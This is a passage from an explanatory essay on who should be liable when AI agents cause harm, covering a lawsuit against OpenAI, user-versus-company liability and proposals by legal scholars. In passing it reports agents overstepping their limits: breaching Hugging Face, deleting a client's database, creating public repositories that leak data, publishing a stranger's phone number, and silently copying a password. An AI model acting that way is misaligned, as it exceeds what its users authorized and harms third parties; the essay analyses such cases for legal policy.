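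A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion may test some of these questions, although it concerns a company's own agents, not a personal deployment. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

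The nonprofit also has to show that it was itself injured, and it cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the intrusion. A court could decide that this doesn't count as an injury and never rule on who answers for an agent. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hadn't sued.

### Should users or AI companies pay?

The case for holding users liable is that they choose the task, control what the agent can access, and benefit from its work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that courts are likely to treat an agent as the instrument of whoever configured it and gave it credentials. Anat Lior, a legal scholar cited in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), goes further and compares AI systems to employees. An employer must pay for harm an employee does on the job, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule applied to personal agents,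 a victim wouldn't have to prove that the user could have foreseen the error.

The comparison between users and employers has limits. An employer can interview, train and dismiss an employee, and usually has insurance. Someone who pays a monthly subscription for an agent can't inspect or retrain the model, and may be unable to compensate a stranger for the loss of a $200,000 database.

Catherine Sharkey, a legal scholar who writes about product liability, is among those who would hold AI companies responsible for defective designs. As Shapira and colleagues summarize the reasoning, a company that has to pay for the harm has a financial incentive to design a safer product. They also cite Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's work on unjust enrichment, under which a court could take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense.

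Who is liable can determine whether a harmful default gets fixed. Suppose an agent with 100,000 users has a default setting that causes strangers an average of $50 of harm per user each year. Checking the setting takes each user an hour a year, which they value at $60. If users are liable, each is better off paying the $50 than checking, and strangers suffer $5 million of harm a year. If the AI company is liable, it will spend $200,000 to change the default rather than pay for that harm.

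The same reasoning favors holding the user liable when only the user could have prevented the harm. An AI company doesn't know which of a user's keys can delete a client's database. If it paid for every such deletion, users would have less reason to secure their keys, and the company might restrict its agent so heavily that careful users suffered too.

Blame also depends on what the user could see. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a company's design keeps users from observing what an agent does, their failure to step in shouldn't excuse the company. Claude Code's saved approvals are a mild example, since the developer who approved a command wasn't told that the tool had made another copy of the password. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that the law can usually assign responsibility when the user controls the outcome or the company can foresee it, and that agents reduce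 both the user's control and the company's ability to foresee what will happen.

According to Stanciuc, a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI companies liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by several senators to make the makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse.

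Dividing responsibility by how the harm came about seems fairer than always choosing the same defendant. Yao (2026) proposes a version of this in *Acting with AI*. If a person and an agent planned the work together, a court would look at how much control the person had, as it does when someone hires a contractor. If the agent drifted from the task, the court would apply product liability and the rules for an employee who leaves the job to run a personal errand. Under this approach, Alexey Grigorev would bear much of the responsibility for the deletion at DataTalks.Club, because he discussed the cleanup with the agent and let it go ahead. The AI company would bear more of the responsibility in the PixelLeak cases, where developers asked for screenshots and agents created public repositories.

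Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorized. That log is normally on the user's computer or the AI company's servers. The customer whose phone number the agent published has no copy, and she would probably have to sue before she could make anyone show it to her.
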